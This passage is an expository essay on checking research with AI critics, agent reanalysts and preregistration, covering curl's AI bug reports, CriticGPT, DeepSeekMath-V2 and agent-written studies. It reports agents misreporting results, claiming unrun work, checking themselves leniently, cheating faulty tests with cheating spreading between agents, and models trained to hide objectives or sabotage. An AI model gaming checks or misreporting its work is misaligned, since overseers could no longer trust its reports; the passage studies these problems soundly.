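If a researcher fixes the analysis before seeing the data, the choice cannot depend on the result, so $\lambda$ is 1 and the p-value needs no correction. This requires no reruns and gives the best chance of detecting an effect, provided the researcher has chosen the right outcome. Someone who had registered a test of psychological distress would have missed the programme's effect on employment. A compromise is to let an agent explore half of the data and test its chosen analysis on the other half, though each step then has a smaller sample.

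Preregistration does not prevent p-hacking when a language model does the measuring if the researcher has already tried the model. A researcher who wants a model to classify thousands of texts can try many prompts, find one that gives the desired answer, and only then register a plan to use it. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose that researchers register their prompts, settings and analysis, along with a rule for which future models qualify. The study then uses the first qualifying model released after the registration date, so the researcher cannot tune the prompts to that model before registering them.

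Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with no effect to find. In one, models looked for AI-written text among 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the other, they judged which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories, when the second day was no more likely to be lower than the first. The test covered 20 models and 11 combinations of prompts and settings. A combination that produced a false effect with one model usually did not produce it with the next (17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries). Thomas and colleagues also preregistered their own experiment, in which 6 of 7 false effects disappeared with the next model.

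The diary figure is less impressive than it seems, because a result counted as a false effect if the model chose the second day at least 53% of the time. A model guessing at random on 100 pairs would reach that threshold about 31% of the time, while a conventional one-sided test would require 59%. The false effects carried over in 27% of cases, which may be little more than chance. That rate also suggests that tuning a prompt to one model gave the researcher little advantage with the next.

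Waiting for a better model would not be enough. Four of the six models released after the registration still produced a false effect with at least one combination, and a researcher who had not committed to a plan could have searched for it. Someone who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited a median of only about ten days for the next model. A researcher could secretly register many plans and report the one that worked, so registries would have to make every plan public.

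These methods are not interchangeable, because each one tests the result against a different kind of change.

| Method | What changes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing the analysis in advance | Nothing after the plan | How often would chance alone give a result this strong with this analysis? |
| Selective replay | The data | How often would chance give a result this strong when this agent chooses this analysis? |
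| m-value | The analysis | How unusual is the estimate among those from other plausible analyses of the same data? |
| Preregistering for the next model | The language model that does the measuring | Does the result survive with a model that nobody could have tuned it to? |

An agent can still misreport a correct p-value. Balani and Panda gave a language model fixed summaries of statistical results and varied only the instructions. With a neutral prompt, the model described a clear effect correctly in all 30 runs. When they told it to be as critical as possible, it wrongly cast doubt on the effect in 29 of 30, for example by calling the sample too small. When they asked it to look hard for positive signs in a study that was too small to be conclusive, it drew an unjustified conclusion every time, usually that the study had credibly found no effect, although the data could not rule one out.

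## Rewarding AI critics for real errors and not for false alarms

A second language model can check an agent's report or a published paper for unjustified conclusions. But a model told to find errors will usually list some, even when the work contains none. Anyone who uses an AI critic therefore has to track both recall, the share of real errors that the critic finds, and precision, the share of its objections that are real errors.

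### A bounty when reports are cheap

Bounties for human reviewers rely on the effort of writing an error report to deter people who don't think they have found something. A language model removes most of that effort. Suppose a software project pays $500 for each valid report. Someone who submits a model's guess with a 1% chance of being right earns $5 on average for a minute's work. If the developers need an hour to check each guess, they spend about 100 hours on checking for each valid report.

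The developers of curl had this problem. curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with many billions of installations, and the project used to pay people who found security holes in it. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a talk by curl's lead developer, examines one typical bad report. The report complained about a function that did not exist, described a crash that did not happen, and included debugging output that was made up.

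LWN, a news site about free software, describes how Stenberg tried to discourage such reports. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. In January 2026 the project ended the bounty.

Reports kept coming after the bounty ended, but they became much better. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, writes that invented reports practically disappeared in the spring of 2026. All of the hundreds of reports that arrived in the months before October involved AI to some extent, and they were typically accurate. Many included a reproducer, a short program or command that triggers the fault. Ending the bounty may have driven away people who hoped for quick money, but the models also improved during those months, so we cannot tell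 from curl's experience how much each change contributed.

Accurate reports were a burden too. In October, about ten new reports arrived each day, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* newsletter. Each takes hours or days to assess, and people who run similar tools often send the same finding. On 26 October the project began handling all but the most serious reports in public so more people could share the work. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that AI models try strange combinations of options that nobody is likely to use, and that the people running them treat every small discrepancy as a security hole. He says reporters almost never understate a problem.

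One batch of reports shows how much a critic's precision depends on what counts as an error. In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl's developers 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The table gives their verdicts, from *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026).

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| A security vulnerability | 5 |
| An ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner's precision was 11% if only vulnerabilities count and 91% if any bug counts. The 11% partly reflects the fact that the developers had recently raised their standard for a low-severity vulnerability. The report that was completely wrong recommended replacing correct code with a version that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

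### A penalty for false alarms

Suppose a critic gains $v$ for a valid objection and loses $c$ for a spurious one. If it is right with probability $p$, its average reward for objecting is

$$pv-(1-p)c$$

Staying silent earns nothing, so the critic should object only if this is positive, which means

$$p>\frac{c}{v+c}$$

If a bounty has no penalty, $c$ is zero and every guess is worth sending. Paying for every objection, valid or not, is worse because the critic gains nothing extra by being right.

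The best penalty depends on how the objections will be used. A researcher who runs a critic on an unpublished draft loses a few minutes to a false alarm, while a missed error could waste months of work later. Setting $v$ to 9 and $c$ to 1 gives a threshold of 10%. In a public audit that names authors, a false accusation can do lasting harm, and setting $v$ to 1 and $c$ to 9 raises the threshold to 90%.

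A critic might have six possible objections to the tutoring paper and be 95%, 80%, 60%, 40%, 20% and 5% sure of them. If those probabilities are accurate, three of the six are real on average.

| Setting | $v$ | $c$ | Threshold | Objections raised | Real errors among them, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1 | 0 | 0% | 6 | 3.00 |
| Private draft | 9 | 1 | 10% | 5 | 2.95 |
| Public audit | 1 | 9 | 90% | 1 | 0.95 |
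| Excessive penalty | 1 | 99 | 99% | 0 | 0 |

With the excessive penalty, the critic doesn't report even the fault it is 95% sure of. A heavy penalty can also spoil a critic's training. Suppose a correct objection earns 1 point and a false one loses 9. If a new critic is right half the time, its objections score −4 on average. Silence scores 0, so the critic learns to stay silent before it has learned to recognise real errors. A trainer could avoid this by starting with a small penalty and raising it as the critic improves.

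The threshold so far leaves out the adjudicator's time. If judging an objection takes time worth $a$ whatever the verdict, the threshold becomes $(c+a)/(v+c)$. For the private draft, setting $a = 1$ raises the threshold from 10% to 20%. If $a$ is larger than $v$, the threshold is above 100%, so the critic should not report even a fault it is certain of. Some recent reports to curl seem to fit this case, since they describe real bugs that no user has ever run into and that take hours to assess.

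The critic's reward should be larger for errors that matter more. But if the critic's own severity rating determines the reward, the critic has an incentive to exaggerate. The adjudicator can set the reward instead, and reduce it when the critic's rating was too high.

A penalty also has to be hard to escape. Someone who can open a new account loses nothing when the old one is banned. A bounty could require a deposit that the reporter forfeits if the claim is spurious, although that might put off honest newcomers with little money. A model in training can't escape a penalty this way, because the penalty is part of its reward.

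The rule works only if the critic's confidence is accurate. A critic that reports 95% confidence but is right 80% of the time will object in the public audit and lose an average of one point per objection (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9). Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that the confidence scores of current AI critics are too poorly calibrated to show which papers don't need human review.

### Bugs caught and bugs invented

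OpenAI encountered the conflict between recall and precision in CriticGPT, an early AI critic based on GPT-4. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT to review short pieces of code that ChatGPT had written. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe each one as if they had found it in a review. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a second model to predict these ratings and rewarded CriticGPT for critiques that the second model scored highly.

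CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each task. It also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than the reviewers did. Critiques with more claims were more likely both to catch a given bug and to report a false one.

McAleese and colleagues controlled this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest score:

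$$\text{score}=\text{predicted rating}+\lambda\times\text{number of passages criticised}$$

A critique's score is its predicted rating plus $\lambda$ for each objection. Suppose one critique has two objections and a predicted rating of 3.0, while another has five objections and a predicted rating of 2.4. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the short critique wins by 3.2 to 2.9. If $\lambda$ is 0.3, the long one wins by 3.9 to 3.6. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for training ChatGPT, because finding out would have required a separate, expensive training run for each setting.

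Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments and deleted the ones they disagreed with wrote critiques that were about as complete as the model's and had fewer invented bugs. This was a better balance than the model achieved alone at any value of $\lambda$.

In another test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT answers that a contractor had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a contractor who read its critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without a critique, a second contractor gave such answers a rating that low only 6% of the time. The critic was clearly useful, but about three-quarters of its alarms did not reveal a problem that serious.

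### Why 99% recall is not enough

Recall has risen sharply since then. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measure it with the Classification of Research Errors and Defects (CRED), a list of faults that can occur in economics papers about the effects of policies. The first reasoning models found fewer than a third of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99 in 100. The lowest price of finding half the errors fell about ninetyfold in a year.

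The 99% applies to papers with a single planted error. Models find a smaller share of the errors when a paper contains several, as badly flawed papers often do. The benchmark also covers only the faults on its list. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision separately, with a human expert as adjudicator. They used Codex 5.5, which had the best recall when they chose it, so their precision result is for a different model from the one that reached 99%.

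Even with such high recall, most of a critic's alarms can be false. Suppose a critic examines 100 papers, 10 of which contain a serious error, and flags 99% of the flawed papers and 20% of the sound ones. On average, it will raise 9.9 correct alarms and 18 false ones, so its precision is 9.9/27.9, or 35.5%.

If $b$ is the share of papers with a serious error, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

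$$\text{precision}=\frac{rb}{rb+f(1-b)}$$

The table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Precision |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Recall rises from 99% to 100% | 35.7% |
| False-alarm rate falls from 20% to 2% | 84.6% |
| Half of the papers contain a serious error | 83.2% |
| One paper in a hundred contains a serious error | 4.8% |

Fewer false alarms would help far more than perfect recall, which would make little difference. A critic can easily have a false-alarm rate near 20%. If it makes 20 separate checks on every paper, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 18% of sound papers will fail at least one.

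In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) tested how AI reviewers treat papers that have already passed peer review. Four language models reviewed 200 articles from 20 journals, including *Nature* and *Science*. In 76% of the 800 reviews, the model recommended major revision or rejection, but the rate for individual models ranged from 17.5% to 100%. An editor can't use a model that objects to every paper to identify the weak ones. When Hamroun planted one serious flaw in each article, the models found between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws.

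Hamroun goes too far in taking the harsh recommendations as evidence of low specificity (too many false alarms). Published papers do contain errors, and human reviewers also ask for major revisions to good papers. The low detection rates are harder to dismiss. They may be far below the 99% in CRED partly because Hamroun asked for a general review, while CRED tests for specific kinds of error, and partly because the models differed.

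### Deciding which objections are real

To reward a critic or measure its precision, someone has to decide which of its objections are valid. This is easiest when the organisers plant the errors themselves, because they then know the answers. A team under Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California planted errors in reports of clinical trials, and its preprint made the news in October 2026. *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026) reports that 15 language models found between 53% and 99% of the errors, while people found about 27%.

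The human figure comes from a 2008 study in which 607 reviewers read papers with deliberate mistakes. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* reports a similar result, possibly from the same experiment. Reviewers found an average of three out of nine serious errors, and nearly a quarter found at most one. According to GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors in the 2008 manuscripts and up to 99% in newer ones. Rust's team had put the same 14 types of error into trials published in 2026. The models were less likely to have seen these trials in training, so memory probably does not explain the high scores.

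The comparison somewhat favors the models, because the reviewers in 2008 did not know anyone had planted errors. The scoring also measures only recall. Two other models compared each review with a fixed answer key, so a review that listed all 14 planted errors would match the key perfectly even if it also contained 50 false objections.

Planted errors can be easier to find than natural ones. Suppose someone changes the standard error in the tutoring paper from 1.5 to 0.5. That contradicts the p-value of 0.046, so a careful reader can find the mistake without opening the data. If the researchers had instead copied some scores from the wrong column, the paper's numbers would still agree with each other. Natural errors have also survived the authors' own checks and usually peer review, and they may be of a type that nobody thought to list.

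Planted bugs can also be harder to find than natural ones. The contractors who planted bugs for CriticGPT had to check that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. People found these bugs harder to spot than the natural ones in the study. But somebody had already noticed all the natural bugs, which made them an unusually easy sample.

When an objection concerns code, running the code can settle much of the dispute. Running a reproducer shows whether it crashes curl. A critic that reports a coding error in the tutoring paper can correct the line and rerun the analysis, and if the estimate falls from 3.0 points to 1.2, the error matters. This method requires the data and code, which are unavailable for many papers. It also cannot show whether a crash is a security problem, or whether an analyst should have dropped the blank papers.

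An author can often answer in a minute an objection that a stranger would need a day to check. But the author has a stake in the verdict, and an author who does not reply has not conceded the objection. The curl developers are in a similar position because they judge complaints about their own code. They now judge most of these complaints in public and invite outsiders to comment on reports they have not yet classified.

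Independent experts can judge matters that no program can settle, but they are slow and expensive, and a persuasive review may still be wrong. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports that former journal editors and an AI judge both preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of blind comparisons. These preferences are good evidence that editors find the reviews useful but weaker evidence that the individual objections are correct, because, as McAleese and colleagues warn, style affects people's preferences and obscure claims are hard to check.

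King and Worthington also mention two recent comparisons with conflicting results. For 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. At a cardiology journal, two editors rated reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them, and the AI reviews scored higher on five of seven criteria.

### A critic whose objections face a check

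A critic's reward can depend partly on a second model's assessment of its objections. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses this method for mathematical proofs. Its critic, called a verifier, reads a proof, lists any problems and scores it 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors or 0 if it has a fatal flaw.

Shao and colleagues first collected 17,503 competition problems and had a language model write proofs for them. Mathematicians scored a random sample. If $s$ is their score and $s'$ is the verifier's, the verifier's initial reward was

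$$R=R_{\text{format}}\times(1-|s'-s|)$$

where $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the answer has the required layout and 0 otherwise.

A verifier can earn this reward without finding the real error. Suppose a proof has a fatal gap in its fourth step, so its true score is 0. A verifier that misses the gap, reports a nonexistent mistake in the second step and gives the proof a 0 still earns the full reward.

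To close the loophole, mathematicians rated a set of the verifier's analyses on whether the problems existed and justified the score. Shao and colleagues used these ratings to train a meta-verifier, a model that checks the verifier's objections. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating:

$$R_V=R_{\text{format}}\times(1-|s'-s|)\times R_{\text{meta}}$$

The table shows the rewards for a correctly laid-out answer if the meta-verifier makes no mistakes.

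| Proof | Verifier's score | Problem it describes | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatally flawed | 0 | The real flaw | 1 | 1 |
| Fatally flawed | 0 | An invented flaw | 1 | 0 |
| Fatally flawed | 1 | None | 0 | 0 |
| Sound | 1 | None | 1 | 1 |
| Sound | 0 | An invented flaw | 0 | 0 |

Here, a verifier that raises no objection earns the full reward if the proof is sound and nothing if it is fatally flawed, so never objecting is not a safe strategy. If the verifier must choose between 0 and 1 and can describe any flaw it finds, it earns the most on average by objecting whenever it estimates that a fatal flaw is more likely than not. The earlier rule has the same threshold when $v$ and $c$ are equal.

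With the new reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier both supplied the reward and measured the quality, so part of the gain could come from analyses that the meta-verifier overrates.

As the system's proofs improved, their remaining mistakes became harder for people to find, so Shao and colleagues automated the scoring. They ran the verifier many times on each new proof. When an analysis reported a problem, the meta-verifier checked it several times and a majority vote decided whether to uphold it. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score were upheld, the proof received that score. If no reported problem was upheld, the proof received a 1. The remaining proofs went to human experts or were left out. This procedure replaced human scoring in the last two rounds of training,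 and checks showed that it agreed well with experts. It relies on a stated objection being easier to check than to find.

Shao and colleagues also rewarded the model that writes the proofs for judging its own work honestly. Before this, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. The proof's score now counts for 76% of the reward and the self-assessment for 24%. For a fatally flawed proof, the model receives 0.24 if it accurately describes the flaw and nothing if it claims the proof is correct. The finished system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition in which the best human score was 90.

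Research papers are harder to score this way than proofs. An empirical claim may depend on a data file that the critic cannot see, whereas a proof contains everything needed to judge it. Mathematicians can also usually agree whether a proof works, but economists who gave the tutoring paper an overall score from 0 to 1 might disagree so much that the critic would learn their preferences instead of how to find errors.

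### How critics and adjudicators can be gamed

A critic that learns from rewards can exploit any difference between what is really an error and what the adjudicator accepts as one. It might make complaints too vague to refute, split one fault into five, or bury a weak claim in detail. Reports to curl now run to hundreds of lines and are often repetitive. The organisers can require the critic to identify a specific line or number in each objection and explain how correcting it would change the result. They can also reward the critic only once for each underlying fault, however many objections it raises about it.

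Authors can also exploit an AI critic by wording a paper to influence the model instead of improving the research. King and Worthington list vulnerability to manipulation among the known weaknesses of AI reviewers, and *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) reports on the same problem.

An adjudicator that resembles the critic may accept the same false alarms. Suppose the 27.9 flagged papers from the earlier example go to a second model with the same recall and false-alarm rate. If its mistakes are independent of the first model's, 9.8 flawed papers and 3.6 sound ones remain flagged, and precision rises from 35.5% to 73%. If both models make exactly the same mistakes, precision stays at 35.5%.

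Organisers can measure the adjudicator's leniency by mixing in objections they know are false. Suppose the adjudicator accepts every valid objection but also 40% of the false ones. A critic that is right half the time will appear to have 70% precision, because the adjudicator approves the valid half and 40% of the rest. If $m$ is the measured precision and $e$ is the share of false objections that the adjudicator accepts, the true precision is $(m-e)/(1-e)$, which here is 0.3/0.6, or 50%. The correction is reliable only if the planted objections are as persuasive as the critic's own mistakes.

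## Applying the designs to research done by AI

Suppose an AI agent had written the tutoring paper and reported the gain of 3.0 points. The people in charge of the agent could check its log to see whether it had also run the other seven analyses, and they could reset it and rerun it on other data, as selective replay requires. They would not need its consent, whereas for most papers that ERROR selected, the authors never agreed to a review. Outsiders would still need the company or laboratory that runs the agent to share the files, which it can keep private.

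Keeping up with reviews becomes harder because agents produce so many claims. One community of agents wrote 936 studies in twelve weeks, or about 11 a day, while ERROR completed four reviews in its first 17 months. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), which describes groups of agents working on open-ended research topics, reports that the bottleneck has moved from producing results to reviewing them. It cites a survey of 637 American and British scientists, in which 46% of those whose work AI speeds up said they use over a quarter of the time they gain to check its output. Having other agents do the checking saves that time, but they may run on the same model as the agent that wrote the study and miss the same mistakes.

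### Agents as referees for other agents

The 936 studies came from 936 agents that 35 human-run laboratories set up on a shared preprint server. Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the research platform alphaXiv led the resulting paper, *A Society of AI Scientists*, with colleagues at MIT, Stanford and elsewhere. Maier (2026) describes it in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. People chose the topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Most experiments used small language models so that other agents could rerun them. A ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files behind them.

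Agents that audited the studies recomputed headline findings from the saved output and reproduced every claim they tested. But this check cannot detect a result that was already wrong when the agent saved it. In the final week, one laboratory founded a journal with an agent as editor. When its referees stopped working during a credit outage, the editor read the code of three submissions itself and within 15 minutes found a serious mismatch between the code and the paper's claims in each. One program looked up the answer key, one prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and one script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

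After the editor posted a warning, another agent examined its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant. Recomputing the original figure from the saved files would have given 91.7% again, so a matching result would not have exposed the leak.

The journal's referees normally read only the text. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. If half of all submissions were faulty and the referees objected at these rates, 52% of their objections would concern a faulty paper, compared with 50% if they objected to every paper.

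Testing the criticisms by running code worked much better. A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the original data. Criticisms that the referees had labelled major overturned the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases (49%), and those labelled minor did so in 24 of 120 (20%), so the labels were a rough guide at best.

The agents were weakest at working out what a result means, which code cannot determine. Of 552 abstracts that reported null results, 68% treated a non-significant result as proof of no effect. An estimated tutoring gain of 1.0 points with a standard error of 1.5 is not significant, but it is compatible with a gain of nearly four points.

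Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than people's. According to Maier, however, the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured system for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from human ones. In addition, the raters were two language models that read only the text. All 21 text-only AI judges the researchers tested failed a basic check that used text with its words scrambled.

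### What a manuscript leaves out

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark led from Carnegie Mellon University, shows how much can go wrong between an agent's work and its paper. The team asked ten scientists, most from American national laboratories, for unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and for the conditions a good follow-up must meet. Nine agents attempted all 15 projects and submitted a paper, code and logs for each. An AI grader based on GPT-6 Astra, with access to all the files, judged every submission four times.

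None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. In 90 the paper did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the records, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not done. Some papers had more than one of these faults. A referee with only the manuscript could hardly have found them. For example, one paper reported ten runs with different random starting points when the agent had done nine.

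Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 randomly chosen runs and found that the agents had checked their own work leniently in 58. In one run, Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments off its list of jobs, then used the same list to check whether the jobs were complete. The result was 41 out of 41. A checker would have had to start from the original plan to catch the omission.

A paper failed the integrity check if it broke a single criterion, so the failure rate of 84% sounds worse than it is. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) went back through the grader's verdicts and found that the papers had failed 469 of 2,376 integrity criteria, or about 20%. The papers failed criteria aimed at open cheating, such as typing in a result instead of calculating it, in about 1% of cases. Results also varied widely by agent, with GPT-6 Astra passing the integrity check on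 11 of its 15 papers and six of the nine agents never passing.

GPT-6 Astra was thus both the grader and the best performer, which raises the possibility of favouritism. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the papers again. Claude also rated the papers by OpenAI's agents as the cleanest, so favouritism probably does not explain the ranking. But Claude passed 12 of the 30, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6, so the share of papers that fail depends heavily on the grader.

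They also traced 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. Of the 53 results without proper support, 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to something else, such as a different model, a single run instead of an average, or, in one case, the time a step had taken. The other six had no source. "Fabrication" is therefore the wrong word for most of these errors. Searching the files for a reported number is also a poor test, because it would accept about nine in ten of the unsupported results.

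Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a stricter program. It compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around the same number in the result files, then does the same for ten slightly different numbers, called decoys. It certifies the original number only if its match is good enough and better than the match for every decoy. For the tutoring paper's 3.0, the decoys would include 2.0 and 2.4, which are estimates from other rows of the table and would have similar labels, so the program might fail to certify 3.0 even if it is correct.

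People who checked the program's work agreed with 78 of the 85 numbers it certified. They also found that 80 of the 126 numbers it did not certify were correct, so an uncertified number is worth checking more closely but is not necessarily wrong. A language model given the same evidence recognised nearly all the correct numbers, but it accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the program accepted 7.

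In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) reviewed the raw model calls and all the code behind two agent-written papers. They found no significant reward hacking (earning a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading). The agents had started with more marketable claims but dropped them in favour of negative results. Two papers are too few to tell how often agents behave this way.

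### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent that behaves well alone may behave differently after seeing other agents' work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty. Correct code failed that test. Only code written to cheat the test could pass it, and the instructions forbade cheating. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

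When agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions. When the record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Warnings from honest agents helped, but when the record showed a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. The effect also carried over to new problems within the same conversation, but it largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

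Models differed here as well. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems, so applying the results to research checkers is an inference, but other evidence supports it. Gao and Xiao's agents copied reports they found on a shared computer, and in the community of 936 agents, showing agents each other's scores made them crowd around an early leader. If ten reanalysts of the tutoring data had all seen the first one's accepted answer, their agreement might provide little more evidence than one analysis. Each checker should therefore start in a fresh session, without access to other checkers' work or to earlier verdicts, including rejections.

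### Finding a hidden objective

Isolating checkers keeps them independent but does not show whether they are any good. To test that, organisers can give checkers a case whose answer the organisers already know, as LIGO did with its planted signal. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, have used entire models as such test cases.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a reward-hacking objective and conceal it. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. With only four teams, that result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. The same teams could not repeat the audit once they knew the answer, so researchers have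 since used AI agents as auditors.

In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an agent given the same game succeeded 13% of the time and tended to fix on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%, but someone still has to recognise the right answer in the pool. If ten independent runs each had a 13% chance of success, at least one would succeed 75% of the time, but the wrong answers might look just as plausible.

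*AuditBench* provides a broader test. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained the models not to confess. An auditor based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs when the auditor could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which produced a variety of opening passages for the model to continue. For the hardest type of model to audit, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%.

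Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, so current models may do better. But the scoring was also generous, because a successful run could contain nine false accusations. These figures therefore measure recall and are of little use for judging precision. One tool, which altered a model's internal activity to make it more honest, often caused models to admit to faults they did not have, and the auditor's success rate fell to 22.3%.

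Every model in *AuditBench* had a hidden behavior, so an auditor who suspected all of them would always be right. In a later game designed by Anthropic, a human auditor and an automated one examined three models trained to sabotage work and two harmless ones, and had to predict which were which. Including harmless models makes it possible to count false alarms.

### A protocol for one claim

Organisers could combine these designs to check the claim that tutoring raises scores by 3.0 points. The combination is only a proposal, but researchers have tried most of its parts.

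They would first define the estimand, here the average effect of offering every pupil in the district a tutor. An agent can draft the definition and a person can approve it, as in Gao and Xiao's system. The person should work from the original research question and read the author agent's log only afterward, because the choices that produced the 3.0 could otherwise influence the definition.

The organisers would then remove the paper's result, 3.0, and its conclusions from everything the reanalysts receive, and cut off internet access in case the paper is online. Kohler and colleagues have tested withholding results from AI agents. The organisers could also keep the labels "tutored" and "untutored" shuffled until each reanalyst had finished its code. Researchers have tested this kind of blinding with human teams, but it seems to have only been proposed for agents.

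Thirty agents would then reanalyse the data, each in its own container, with ten running on each of three companies' models. Gao and Xiao tested the use of containers and of a second company's model. If the author agent ran on Claude, at least two of the three groups should run on other models. If the estimates differed, the organisers would trace the difference to particular forks in the analysis.

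The critics, who come next, should see the paper, data, code and full log, but not each other's objections. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a working system of this kind, in which a reviewer from a different model family reruns each study from its records before the author agent revises the paper. Each objection to the analysis should include a script showing how the estimate changes.

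A scoring rule could give a critic one point for each objection that is upheld and subtract one for each that is rejected, so that a critic expects to gain from objecting only when it is more likely right than wrong. Organisers could use an AI agent's points as a training reward or to decide whether to use it as a critic again. DeepSeek has tested rewards for verified objections to mathematical proofs, but the rule is still a proposal for data analysis. A related experiment is under way at MoltJournal, a preprint server run by Petter Törnberg of the University of Amsterdam. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 036* that agents there earn the right to publish only by writing reviews that an editor judges adequate.

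In one of Vaid's experiments, adding a sentence that said code passing the visible tests is accepted raised the number of lone agents that cheated from 4 of 68 to 30 of 68. The instructions should therefore reward a critic for being right, not for passing a named check.

To test the critics, the organisers would slip in copies of papers with planted faults, along with corrected copies to count false alarms. In the tutoring study, they might copy some scores from the wrong column or report a robustness check that the agent never ran. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) tested AI auditors by corrupting claims in agent-written research and giving the auditors the records behind that research. One claim cannot provide enough faults for a useful measurement. Even if critics find 16 of 20 planted faults, their true recall could be anywhere from 56% to 94%, so the organisers should pool results across many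 claims.

Critics have to check a paper again after it is corrected. In the studies behind *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), Claude wrote the reports and another company's model checked them against the raw records. No report passed in fewer than three rounds, partly because some repairs introduced new defects. Surviving many rounds does not show how many faults remain, which is another reason to plant known faults.

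Finally, a person would settle the disputes that a script can't, such as whether to drop the blank papers. Human arbiters have done this for human critics, as Arslan did in the Red Team Challenge. The person should see several analyses side by side. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) showed 48 people either a single AI analysis with an extreme result or several alternatives. People who saw several relied less on the extreme result, and their final beliefs were closer to the middle of the range. Participants rarely thought of alternative analyses on their own when asked what they would try next.

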